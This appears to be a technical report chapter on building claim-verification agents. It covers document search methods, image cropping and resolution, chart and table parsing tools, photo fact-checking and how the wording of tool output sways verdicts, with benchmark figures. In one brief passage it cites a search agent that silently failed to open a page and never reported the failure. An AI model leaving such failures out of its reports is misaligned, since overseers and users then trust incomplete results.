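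Selective reading changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by −0.4 to +40 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and settings, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by +1 to +31. Opus 4.5's largest gains were probably partly due to inputs too long for its 200,000-token window. That explanation fits GPT 5.6 Sol less well, because its window holds over a million tokens and it still gained on every benchmark. Belcak and colleagues estimate that selective reading cost at most a quarter as much, but their figures assume discounts for short windows that providers don't currently offer.

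They found a small loss on another test, FRAMES, which is the closest to fact-checking. Its questions require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Whenever the agent's record of its work grew too long, the agent summarized it and restarted from the summary. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.7 points lower than when the agent kept the full record. A verifier that condenses its notes should keep the locators so that it can reopen a page whose details it has dropped.

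### Searching by words and by meaning

Keyword search returns the passages that contain the query's words. The simplest version looks for an exact string. BM25, a standard ranking formula, ranks a page higher when it contains more of the query's words and gives extra weight to rare words. Keyword search is fast, needs no language model and suits names, dates and quotations. It misses synonyms, words with misread characters and anything that appears only in a picture.

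*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) shows how hard it is to choose search terms. Its benchmark, MADQA, has 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDFs totalling 18,619 pages. Matching single words from a question returned a median of about 4,000 pages, almost all irrelevant. Matching pairs of words cut this to about 24 pages, of which 2.6 per cent were relevant. Three-word phrases returned about one page but found only 51 per cent of the evidence. A verifier that searches for the claim's own wording will often miss evidence that the document contains.

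Embedding search is meant to avoid this dependence on wording. A model converts each chunk of text and the query into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The search then returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query's, so a query about "emissions" can find a passage on "greenhouse gases". The system has to compute the chunk embeddings in advance, and the method is weaker on exact details, since two table rows that differ only in the year get nearly the same embedding.

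Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared the two methods by giving the same agent different search tools. The table shows the share of correct answers and the cost per question.

| Search tools | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and file search | 51.1% (\$6.13) | 57.1% (\$8.61) | 42.9% (\$1.13) |
| Embeddings | 39.1% (\$12.46) | 45.9% (\$19.60) | 26.3% (\$5.73) |
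| Embeddings of labelled chunks | 49.6% (\$7.28) | 49.6% (\$9.34) | 33.8% (\$3.50) |
| Keyword search and labelled chunks | 51.9% (\$5.31) | 53.4% (\$8.10) | 45.1% (\$1.77) |

Plain embeddings did worst and usually cost the most, because the agent kept searching. Often the problem was that a chunk cut from the middle of a table had lost its column headings, so neither the search nor the agent could tell what the numbers meant. For the set-up in the third row of the results table, the researchers added the document's name and date, the page header and any table title to each chunk, which recovered much of the loss. The first and last rows differ by only one to five questions per model, too few to say which of those two set-ups is better. Treasury Bulletins repeat many headings for decades, which probably favours keyword search. Documents with more varied wording might give embeddings an advantage.

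### Opening pages and searching again

A tool can also return a whole page, either the best match for a query or the page with a given number. Opening a page by number works when a citation or table of contents supplies the number, though the printed number may differ from the page's position in the file. A page uses more tokens than an excerpt, but it keeps a table together with its headings and footnotes unless the table continues onto the next page.

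Finding the right document is easier than finding the right page. On MADQA, Gemini 3 Pro with Google's built-in file search had an F1 of 94 out of 100 for citing the right documents and 70 for the right pages. GPT-5 with OpenAI's file search scored 67 for documents and 29 for pages. A verifier that cites only a file may therefore be relying on the wrong page.

Repeated search lets the verifier use each result to choose the next query. On MADQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 78.6 per cent of questions with the single-pass file search and 82.2 per cent when it could run several keyword searches and look at the pages. GPT-5 rose from 49.6 to 77.7 per cent. The two set-ups also used different search engines, so repetition may not explain the whole gain.

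The first query matters less when an agent can try again, but agents started well behind people. People answered about half of the questions after one search, whereas Gemini 3 Pro answered about 12 per cent and needed around nine steps to catch up. The stronger models also changed their wording more after a failed search. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* measures this by the distance between the embeddings of successive queries, which averaged 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a change that is easy to make. After a failed search for "emissions fell", an agent could try "carbon footprint" or "tonnes CO2" before "emissions decreased".

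Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse when it had more freedom to search. With plain keyword search, it got 80.6 per cent of the questions right. When it could write its own programs to search the collection, it got 70.5 per cent right, read over 270 million tokens and cost \$850.

Agents can also stop too early. The Treasury often revises its figures in later bulletins. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues told their agents to use the latest version, but the agents frequently took the first plausible number. Attempts to make them check for revisions often led to repeated searches that filled the context window, and the agents lost track of results they had already confirmed. Stopping too early is also a risk with the annual report, because page 9 still shows the old 470,000 tonnes. One search specifically for a revised or conflicting figure is a reasonable compromise.

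### Searching pictures of pages

A search system can skip text recognition and work from images of the pages. *VISOR* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that computes embeddings for small patches of each page image and compares them with the words of the query. Such a search could find the emissions chart on page 131 directly.

To save tokens, VISOR returns one page per search. The model writes down anything useful from the page and may enlarge part of it. It then searches again or answers. Only the notes and the last two steps stay in the context window, and the system repeats the original question at every step to keep the search focused. When Shen and colleagues removed the notes but still discarded old pages, accuracy on SlideVQA, a set of questions about slide decks, fell from 72 to 51 per cent.

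VISOR's training rewards also discourage stopping too early. The model loses a full point if it misses any page it needs, and half a point if it stops as soon as it has them all. It loses nothing for exactly one further search, and a little for each search if it runs two or more. In real use, nothing confirms that the model has found every page, so the extra search acts as a check.

VISOR found all the necessary pages for 84 per cent of the SlideVQA questions while fetching 2.3 pages on average. ViDoRAG, which always fetches ten, found them all for 91 per cent but answered only 64 per cent correctly, compared with VISOR's 72. Shen and colleagues blame the irrelevant pages, and a separate test supports them: as they gave a model more retrieved pages, its accuracy first rose and then fell. Even with exactly the right pages, the model answered only 67 per cent correctly. All these systems used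 a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably handle extra pages better.

It is still unclear whether image search beats text search. On MADQA, a small system that searched page images scored 68 for citing the right pages and a small text-only system scored 43, but the two also differed in other ways. Even when a page is found by its image, the model may read it better as text. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of their text, accuracy fell from 74 to 53 per cent. It improved only on documents whose formatting carried meaning, from 40 to 52 per cent. For a document like the annual report, it is probably safest to search both text and images and to compare the two versions of any page the verdict depends on.

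### Agents and people on the same documents

On MADQA, people using the same keyword search as the agents answered 82.2 per cent of questions correctly, the same score as Gemini 3 Pro, the best agent. People who were given the right pages answered 99.4 per cent correctly. Nearly all of the human errors therefore came from the search, or from tiredness and distraction while searching.

The agents' errors were more mixed. Of 3,273 wrong answers, 35.7 per cent came from the wrong document, 23.0 per cent from the wrong page of the right document and 28.8 per cent from misreading the right page. In the remaining 12.6 per cent, the agent declined to answer. Retrieval caused about 59 per cent of all errors, but this average includes many weak models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the wrong document for only 4 per cent of questions and misread the right page for about 9 per cent. Better search will do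 little for a model that mostly misreads, so it helps to measure how many errors come from retrieval and how many from reading in the model a verifier will use.

People and Gemini 3 Pro also failed on different questions. Of the 107 questions that only one of them got right, people solved 54 and the model solved 53. This is a good reason to send a verifier's failed searches to a person.

OfficeQA found a larger gap between agents and people, in the agents' favour. Three annotators and three agents tried 30 of the questions using the original PDFs. The people averaged 35 per cent correct and took 31 minutes per question, while the agents averaged 50 per cent and took 15 minutes. When given the right pages, the people scored 51 per cent and the agents 71 per cent. The annotators often picked a figure with a similar name, answered in the wrong units or mistyped a digit. These questions involve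 much more calculation than MADQA's, which probably explains why people did so much worse even with the right pages.

Human scores are modest on older benchmarks too. *DocDancer* (2026) lists human scores of 81.2 per cent on DocBench and 65.8 per cent on MMLongBench-Doc, whose 135 documents average 47.5 pages. A verifier that matched people on MMLongBench-Doc would still be wrong about a third of the time. All these agent scores come from models released in 2025 or early 2026, so current models would probably do better.

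### When a claim needs several pages

The claim about the 12 per cent fall needed the chart on page 131 and the footnote on page 188. Suppose a claim needs $k$ pages and the search finds each one with probability $r$, independently of the others. The probability of finding them all is $r^k$. With three pages and $r = 0.9$:

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

A search that finds nine pages in ten therefore finds all the evidence for only 73 per cent of such claims. If a second, reworded search found half of the missed pages, $r$ would rise to 0.95 and the share of claims with complete evidence would rise to 86 per cent.

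In practice, searches for the three pages are correlated. If the pages use the same vocabulary, one good query may find them all and one bad query may miss them all, so the true figure is above 73 per cent. Pages on different subjects are harder to bring together. On MADQA, accuracy dropped by 38 points when the evidence came from passages on dissimilar subjects, but the number of pages between them made no difference. The best agent scored 82 per cent overall and 67 per cent on questions that needed several pages of one document.

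### When "not found" may count as "refuted"

A search that finds nothing is also evidence, and its weight depends on how good the search is. Let $p$ be the probability, before searching, that the document contains evidence for the claim, and let $r$ be the probability that the search finds such evidence if it is there. If the search never mistakes an irrelevant passage for evidence, then after an empty search the probability that the evidence exists is

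$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9 per cent. With $r = 0.6$, it is 0.20 / 0.70, or 29 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, the search would have to find about 99 per cent of what is there.

The chance that a search has missed evidence also depends on how likely the evidence was to exist before the search. According to *DocLens* (2025), 20.6 per cent of the questions in MMLongBench-Doc have no answer in the document, so evidence exists for about 79 per cent. If a search then finds nothing, the chance that the evidence exists is still 28 per cent when $r = 0.9$ and 61 per cent when $r = 0.6$.

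The value of $r$ depends on the kind of evidence. A text search may find 90 per cent of relevant sentences but none of the numbers that appear only in charts. If the evidence could only be in a chart, $r$ is zero and an empty search doesn't change the probability. A builder can estimate $r$ by running the search on claims whose evidence people have already located, separately for prose, tables, charts and scans. Differently worded searches of the same faulty text aren't independent attempts, because they will all miss the same misread page.

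The formula also holds only if the search ran. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that could not open a World Bank page and never reported the failure to the model that had sent it. A tool that shows only its first few matches can also make a partial search look complete.

When even a perfect search finds no support for a claim, it shows only that the document contains none. This counts as a refutation only if there is reason to expect that the document would support the claim if it were true. Usually that is because the claim is about the document itself, such as that a sentence appears on page 40, or because the document is a complete list, such as a register of every licensed plant, where a missing entry means there is no licence. In both cases the verifier must also have searched every place where the evidence could be, using readable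 text and working tools. Otherwise it should return "not enough evidence" and list what it searched.

If the verifier has read all 214 pages of the annual report, including the charts, and found nothing about coal boilers, it may return "refuted" for the claim that the report mentions the closure of two boilers. It should return "not enough evidence" for the claim that the company closed them.

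## Reading images, charts and tables

After a search finds page 131 of the annual report, the verifier still has to read the bar chart there. On MADQA, misreading the right page caused more than a quarter of the agents' errors. A model that accepts images can look at the whole page, but the labels may be too small to read, or several bars may look alike. Image tools are meant to help with these problems.

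### Tools that work on images

The most common image tool is crop and zoom. The verifier specifies an image and the corners of a rectangle, and software cuts out the rectangle, enlarges it and returns it as a new picture. A text recognition (OCR) tool reads one region and returns the characters, ideally with their positions. Most systems already convert whole pages to text before a search, but this tool gives the verifier a second reading of a doubtful number.

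A parser returns the data behind a chart or table as text. For page 131, it might return "2024: 500,000; 2025: 440,000". The verifier can compare this text with a claim directly, but it can't detect a parsing error without checking the original image.

Two more tools are mainly useful for photographs. A comparison tool gives the model two pictures and a prompt to describe how they differ. Reverse image search takes a picture and returns similar ones, along with the web pages where they appear. It might reveal, for example, that a photograph of "yesterday's flood" was already online five years ago.

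Some systems can also repair poor images. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSearch-VL*, gave a search agent tools to sharpen blurred photos, straighten skewed pages and raise the resolution of small images, because a search with an unreadable picture tends to fail. Leaving the repair examples out of the training data lowered the average score on three benchmarks only from 64.6 to 63.3. Those benchmarks don't concentrate on damaged images, so the small drop is weak evidence about how much repair helps with bad scans. Software that raises resolution fills in missing detail by guesswork, so a verifier shouldn't rely on a digit that is legible only after such a repair.

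### Resolution

The effect of shrinking on small print is easy to calculate. An A4 page is 11.69 inches high, so a scan at 300 dots per inch is about 3,508 pixels high. A point is 1/72 of an inch, which gives 8-point type, a common size for footnotes and chart labels, a height of

$$\frac{8}{72} \times 300 \approx 33 \text{ pixels}$$

If software shrinks the page to a height of 1,000 pixels, the type shrinks with it:

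$$33.3 \times \frac{1000}{3508} \approx 9.5 \text{ pixels}$$

The digits take up only about two thirds of that, and at six or seven pixels a 3, a 6 and an 8 are easy to confuse. Cropping from the original scan brings the type back to 33 pixels. The tool has to keep the original file, because enlarging a crop from the shrunken copy only makes the blurred shapes bigger.

Real limits vary a good deal. Each image token in Claude covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a limit on tokens is also a limit on resolution. Anthropic allows 4,784 tokens per image on Claude 4.7 and later, and 1,568 on older models. Under its published rule, the 300-dot scan shrinks to 1,623 by 2,296 pixels on the newer models and 924 by 1,307 on the older ones. Type of 8 points is then about 22 pixels high on the newer models and 12 on the older ones. A crop of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels from the scan, about 8.5 centimetres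 square on paper, fits both limits without shrinking.

Other systems work with far fewer pixels. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a photo-checking agent on images of at most 262,144 pixels. An A4 page of that size would be about 609 pixels high, and its 8-point type would be less than 6 pixels high. Heavy JPEG compression can also make text hard to read, especially after repeated compression.

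### Coordinates and margins

To crop a region, the verifier has to give its position. A model such as Claude gives positions in the image it processed, which may be smaller than the file the tool cuts from. If the processed image measures $w \times h$ pixels and the original $W \times H$, a point $(x, y)$ in the first lies at

$$(X, Y) = \left(x\,\frac{W}{w},\; y\,\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

in the second.

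Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are within the 1,568-pixel limit for older Claude models, but the page takes up 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, which is over the patch limit, so the system shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels. A table corner that the model places at (462, 653.5) is at (537.5, 760) on the original scan. A tool that crops the original without converting the coordinates cuts about 106 pixels too high, or 2 centimetres on paper, which is enough to return the wrong rows.

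The system then adds an empty margin at the bottom and right to fill out the last patches, which makes the page 924 by 1,316. Developers should ignore this margin when converting coordinates, because dividing by 1,316 instead of 1,307 produces an error that grows to about 10 pixels at the foot of the page, most of the height of a line of 8-point type.

The conversion also changes with the model. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, the longest side can be up to 1,568 pixels for the Claude 4.6 models and 2,576 for Opus 4.7, so switching models can shift every crop without an error message. The resizing rules in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* depend on the model and the level of detail the developer selects.

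The safest method is to shrink each page to a known size, send that copy to the model and crop from the original. Developers can also set Anthropic's interface to reject oversized images instead of shrinking them. That setting doesn't cover PDFs. Anthropic's servers turn PDF pages into images at a size the developer can't control, so a verifier that crops from PDFs should make its own page images.

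Many crop tools use a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction instead of pixels. A position $x$ then lies at $xW/1000$, whatever the size of the image the model saw. If the verifier crops a crop, the tool has to add the starting point of the first one. For a crop that starts at $X_0$ and is $W_c$ pixels wide, the position on the page is

$$X = X_0 + x\,\frac{W_c}{1000}$$

The locator in the final verdict should use page positions, since a person checking it will open the page and not the crop.

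Models locate things only approximately, so the tool should also add some space around the rectangle. A tight crop of the two bars on page 131 might cut off the words "thousand tonnes" beside the axis. Anthropic advises against removing important context just to enlarge text. If the bars and the axis title are too far apart for one readable crop, the tool could return two.

### ToolSciVer: separate tools for tables, charts and figures

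Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, trained small open models to check claims about tables and figures in scientific papers. The model receives a claim, the images and some text such as captions, and answers "supported" or "refuted". Before answering it can make up to five calls, one at a time, to these tools:

- For tables, OCR first converts the image into rows and columns. The model then asks for one row or one column by number.
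- For charts, a parser returns labels, series names and values as text. The parser is itself a stronger vision model.
- For other figures, such as those with several panels, the model can crop and enlarge a region.

The training aims to make the model use tools selectively. The model attempts each claim several times, and the training then favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. The score of one attempt is

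$$R = s\,(r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}) + 0.1\,r_{\text{length}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards a readable final answer, and the last two terms penalise overlong replies and failed tool calls. The factor $s$ depends on the fewest calls that any correct attempt in the group needed. If one attempt succeeded without tools, $s$ is 0.90 for a correct attempt with one call and 0.5 for one with five. If the fewest calls needed was one, $s$ is 1 for a correct attempt with one call and 0.71 for one with three.

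Without this factor, Qwen3.5-4B made 1.05 calls per claim and was right on 77.0 per cent of the claims in SciVer, one of the two test sets. With it, the model made 0.74 calls, wrote replies half as long and got 81.2 per cent right.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciVer and on MuSciClaims, whose claims concern figures from biology, physics and chemistry. "Untrained" means the model had the tools but was not trained to use them.

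| Model | SciVer: no tools | Untrained | ToolSciVer | MuSciClaims: no tools | Untrained | ToolSciVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.8 | 66.8 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.4 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 76.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.4 | 60.0 | 76.4 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 73.9 | 65.9 | 76.5 | 73.7 | 68.9 | 74.3 |

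ToolSciVer beat the same model without tools in all ten comparisons, by 0.6 to 17.6 points. Adding tools without training lowered the SciVer scores of four models and left the fifth unchanged. On MuSciClaims, it helped three models and hurt two.

Some of the SciVer figures should be read with caution because the rows may not all cover the same claims. The paper lists 2,000 test claims, but the percentages for Qwen3.5-4B are consistent with a test of 1,000, while those for the InternVL models without tools are consistent with 2,000.

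Training also improved the choice of tool. On tables, 89 per cent of the trained model's calls went to the table tools, and on charts 74 per cent went to the chart parser. Figures with several panels were harder, with only 54 per cent of calls going to the crop tool and about half of all calls failing to run. In a check of 300 examples, the trained model obtained the evidence it needed in 90 per cent of cases, against 83 per cent for the same model without tools. On tables, untrained tool use was worse than no tools (87 per cent against 93), presumably because the model retrieved the wrong row or column.

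It is less clear that the specialised tools themselves caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues also trained the models on the same claims with two older methods, VTool-R1 and OpenThinkIMG, which use more general image-editing tools. ToolSciVer usually scored higher, but it tied with VTool-R1 on SciVer with Qwen3.5-4B and scored 80.0 to OpenThinkIMG's 84.4 with Qwen3.5-9B.

The training also improved the model's judgement when it had no tools. Given a correct text description of the visual evidence instead of images, the trained Qwen3.5-4B judged 71.7 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 60.3 per cent for the original model. Zhou and colleagues did not train a model without tools on these claims, so their results can't separate the effect of better tool use from that of better judgement.

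They warn that parser errors carry over into the verdict, especially with dense tables, small labels and charts with several series, and that training cannot fully make up for them. If a parser misread the 440,000 on page 131 as 410,000, the verifier would compute a fall of 18 per cent and reject a correct claim. The locator would still point to the right chart, so the verdict would look well supported. This is another reason to check a number that decides the verdict against the image. If the two readings differ, the verifier should not pick one without further evidence.

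### What crop-and-zoom training adds

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the gain from such training comes through the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had never practised cropping, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The tasks were questions about small details in large images. At regular points during training, they tested each model with the crop tool and without it. The change in accuracy with the tool then splits into two parts:

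$$\text{change with tool} = \text{change without tool} + \text{change in the gap between them}$$

Over the whole of training, the second part made up 30 per cent of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL, so most of the improvement was in the model itself. A control run supports this, because models trained without any tool reached almost the same tool-free accuracy as those trained with one (64.4 per cent against 63.6 for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8 against 68.1 for Qwen3-VL).

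These shares count both increases and decreases. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's contribution was negative because accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it. Cropping was useful at the start, when Qwen3-VL scored 61.2 per cent with the tool and 53.0 without, but its advantage shrank as the model learned to see more unaided.

The gap at any moment is itself a difference between two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{tool corrects a wrong answer}) - P(\text{tool spoils a right one})$$

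If a tool corrects 12 answers in 100 and spoils 5, accuracy is 7 points higher with the tool than without it. Training mainly reduced the number of spoiled answers, while the number of corrected ones levelled off or fell. Giving Qwen2.5-VL a small extra reward for correct answers that used the tool increased both corrected and spoiled answers. For a verifier, spoiled answers are verdicts that would have been right without the tool, and an overall accuracy score doesn't show how many there are.

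Ma and colleagues also sorted some of the failures by hand. There were 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the crop tool, both before and after training, and still failed with the tool after training. The model never cropped in 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of these, it should have cropped in 82. In the remaining 99 questions, it cropped the wrong region in 52 and cropped the right region but answered wrongly in 37, and the target was still too small or unclear in 10. By this count, a more precise crop tool would fix only a minority of the failures. The model is small and dates from 2025, and the images were not documents, so the proportions may be quite different for a current verifier, but the categories should still be useful.

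### Common misreadings and how to spot them in a log

ToolSciVer's software records each tool call's name and inputs, whether it ran, and the type of any failure. These records can identify failed calls, but not calls that run without error and return the wrong row. Tracing a misreading also requires logging the returned text or image and the number the model took from it. The examples below are variations on the emissions chart.

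- **Axis.** The vertical axis starts at 400,000 tonnes, so the second bar is only 40 per cent as tall as the first, and the verifier reports a fall of 60 per cent. The crop in the log lacks the axis numbers, and the reported ratio matches the heights of the bars.
- **Unit.** The axis title is "thousand tonnes", and the verifier reports 440 tonnes. The tool return contains a bare number, and the error is a factor of exactly 1,000.
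- **Legend.** The chart has one colour for the company's own emissions and another for its suppliers', and the verifier reads the wrong one. Its figures match the other series exactly. The legend is missing from the crop, or the parser returned values without series names.
- **Neighbouring row.** The verifier asks a table tool for row 7 when it needs row 8, perhaps because the tool counts the heading as a row. The number in the verdict is in the table, one line away, and the row label in the return doesn't match the claim.
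- **Wrong crop.** The returned picture does not contain the thing the model described. If the crops miss by more the further they are from the top left corner, the tool probably failed to convert the coordinates. If every miss within an enlarged region has the same offset, the tool probably forgot to add the region's starting point. Irregular misses suggest that the model itself misjudged the position.

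Software can catch some of these errors before the verdict. A table tool can always return the column headings and row label with the values, so the verifier can reject a row whose label doesn't match the claim.

### Photographs as evidence

A verifier checking a photograph has to establish what the photograph shows, and when and where it was taken. The pixels contain very little of this information. Claude models don't receive an image's metadata, such as the date stored in the file, and Anthropic warns that they cannot tell whether an image is AI-generated.

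Whether AI made an image is also a separate question from whether the event it shows happened. Wang and colleagues built EviScene to judge the event. It receives a picture without a stated claim, infers one from the picture, investigates it with up to 24 tool calls and returns "supported" or "refuted". An AI-generated picture of something that happened counts as supported.

They tested it on 1,527 images, using a trained version of Qwen3.5-9B. They then removed one group of tools at a time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and refuted images. The last column gives the share of images for which the agent reached the right verdict and gave enough evidence for it.

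| Tools | Balanced accuracy | Right verdict with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.1% | 52.3% |
| No web search | 74.4% | 35.9% |
| No image search | 74.5% | 40.0% |
| No page reading or image comparison | 76.6% | 46.0% |

Each tool removal weakened the agent's evidence much more than it reduced the accuracy of its verdicts. Without web search, the agent can often still guess correctly from the picture, but it can no longer show why the guess is right. Even when the agent had every tool, about a third of its correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence.

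The test does not isolate the value of reverse image search, because "image search" also covers searching for pictures by words. It also does not measure the value of the cropping and text recognition tools, which stayed on throughout. The agent had trained with all the tools, and one trained without web search might have learned to cope better without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the evidence after helping to select and correct the agent's training examples, so its grades may have favoured the trained agent.

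EviScene's instructions are a good example of how to handle image search. The agent must treat every reverse search result as a lead and confirm it by reading the page or comparing the pictures. A search with no match does not prove that the event is fake. When comparing two pictures, the model first decides whether they show the same scene, and then whether they come from the same original photograph. It reports an edit only if it can see one directly, and ignores differences in cropping, lighting or compression unless they change the facts.

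*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes a simpler system for checking claims that combine text and images. Human annotators used reverse image search for more than half of the evidence in AVerImaTeC, a dataset of such claims. The system retrieves seven passages similar to the claim from a prepared text collection. It also sends each image to Google Lens, drops pages published after the claim and keeps up to nine of the rest. GPT-5.1 then writes the evidence and the verdict in a single call, which costs 1.3 cents on average, excluding image search and page fetching.

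The system came third in the dataset's public competition with a score of 0.35, against 0.55 for the winner and 0.11 for the organisers' baseline. The score is the share of claims with both a correct verdict and adequate evidence. Google Lens often returned nothing for older claims or explicit images, and Facebook and Instagram blocked the software that fetches pages. Ullrich and Drchal didn't test the system without reverse search, so how much reverse search contributed is unknown here too.

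Ullrich and Drchal's design also limits what reverse image search can contribute. GPT-5.1 receives the claim's image and the text of the pages that Google Lens found, but not the pictures on those pages, because they worried that the model would mix up the images. The text can show that a similar picture appeared in 2019, but the model can't detect that someone has since changed a sign in the background without a tool that compares the two pictures.

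A verifier can detect an altered photo by comparing it with the original. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes running his fact-checking agent overnight on 82 photos from X. One showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent found the original, taken on a film set and published in February 2023, in which he wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in his hand, the direction of his gaze, a truck's taillight and a white car matched in both photos, so someone had altered the clothes in the photo from X.

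Another picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the game *San Andreas* in 2004. It carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI image generators add. The watermark would have shown immediately that AI had made or edited the picture, but the agent had no tool to read it. It looked for other evidence and found Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, which ruled out the 2004 date because the Xbox edition didn't reach North American shops until June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, which ruled out the childhood outing altogether.

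Caulfield calls the 82 checks brilliant but adds that they need human validation. He doesn't count the errors, so the examples show what such an agent can find but not how often it is wrong.

A reader for SynthID, a watermark that some AI image generators add, would be useful in any verifier that handles photographs. Caulfield checked a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened and found the watermark by hand in about thirty seconds. The result didn't show which part of the picture AI had made or changed. It also didn't settle whether Kennedy wore a brace, and a genuine photograph in an auction catalogue shows that he did. Finding no watermark would prove even less, because not every generator adds one and people can fake a picture without AI.

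## How the wording of a tool's output changes verdicts

A tool can search the right document and work as designed but still mislead the verifier, because the verifier receives only the text that the formatter prints. If that text doesn't say that the search stopped partway through, the verifier usually can't detect it, because it can't read the tool's code or query the database directly.

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied this problem in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search a digitised archive of 17,807 historical documents. The search tools worked, but the formatters had four kinds of defect.

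- Hidden search limits. One tool searched only the first million characters of each text. When it found nothing, the formatter printed "Searched the FULL text". In a transcript of 1,031,201 characters, one search term began at position 1,000,072, so the tool missed it.
- Hidden caps on results. A search by date fetched at most 20 documents, and the formatter then printed "Found 20 document(s)". For 1920, the archive held 4,772.
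- Estimates printed as facts. A tool guessed the page number of a match from how far through the text it appeared, and a draft of the formatter printed the guess as an ordinary page number. A code review caught this before release, and Jeffries recreated it for the experiment.
- Identifiers from an unnamed numbering system. Documents and page scans had separate sets of numbers, and the output did not indicate which set a number came from. Nearly every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan, so looking up the wrong kind returned a real page and no error. The assistant once cited a document number as a scan and so pointed to the wrong item.

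### One result in two wordings

Jeffries built 40 test cases, ten for each defect, and presented each case's tool result in two wordings, one incomplete and one complete. For 1920, the incomplete wording began "Found 20 document(s)". The complete wording began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" and warned that the list was not exhaustive. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each case five times in each wording, for a total of 1,200 agent runs. Two models graded the answers against lists of forbidden claims written in advance, and a person settled their disagreements. Eight cases were used to tune the grading, so the agent results cover the other 32.

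To test verifiers, Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case, such as "The archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920." The same three models then judged whether the tool output supported that answer, once with each wording.

| Defect | Agents' answers with a forbidden claim: incomplete wording | Complete wording | Verifiers accepting the false answer: incomplete wording | Complete wording |
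|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden search limit | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hidden cap | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Estimate printed as fact | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unnamed numbering system | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three defects, verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the incomplete wording and never with the complete wording. The answers were identical, so the wording must have caused the change. A verifier that reads "Found 20 document(s)" has little reason to object to a total of 20, so accepting it isn't necessarily careless. If the verifier reads 4,772 instead, it can see the contradiction at once. Verifiers also accepted 92 to 95 per cent of the false answers that agents had written themselves for these three defects.

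The complete wording hardly helped with identifiers. In these cases the user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Just 7 of 120 answers based on the complete wording correctly stated that there was no scan number. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs. That seems sensible, but the repair was also weak, since the only visible change in the published example is from "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]". A plain sentence such as "this is not a scan number" might have worked better.

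### A stricter question does not replace a missing fact

A verifier could be asked whether the answer is correct instead of whether the output supports it. Jeffries tested this with 46 false answers that agents had written after reading tool output with a hidden limit or cap. Two verifiers from other companies judged each answer under both questions, first with the tool output alone and then with the missing facts added. The table shows how often they accepted the false answers.

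| Question | Tool output alone | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is it correct? | 98% | 0% |

The stricter question alone made no difference, because nothing in the output contradicted the answer. The facts alone helped only partly. A verifier asked whether an answer is supported, rather than whether it is true, can reasonably ignore facts that the agent never saw. With both changes, the verifiers rejected every false answer. Jeffries reports acceptance rates only for false answers, so the study does not show whether these changes would also make verifiers reject correct ones.

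### Facts and instructions

The complete wording also contained instructions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of disclosing the facts. In the example with a hidden search limit, the complete version included an instruction not to report the term as absent, while the incomplete version allowed the model to report that the term did not appear in the transcript. Some of the improvement may come from replacing a bad instruction with a good one. The agents also received only one tool return and could not search again, although they could in real use. Jeffries chose the cases because of known defects in one system, so the rates do not indicate how common such defects are.

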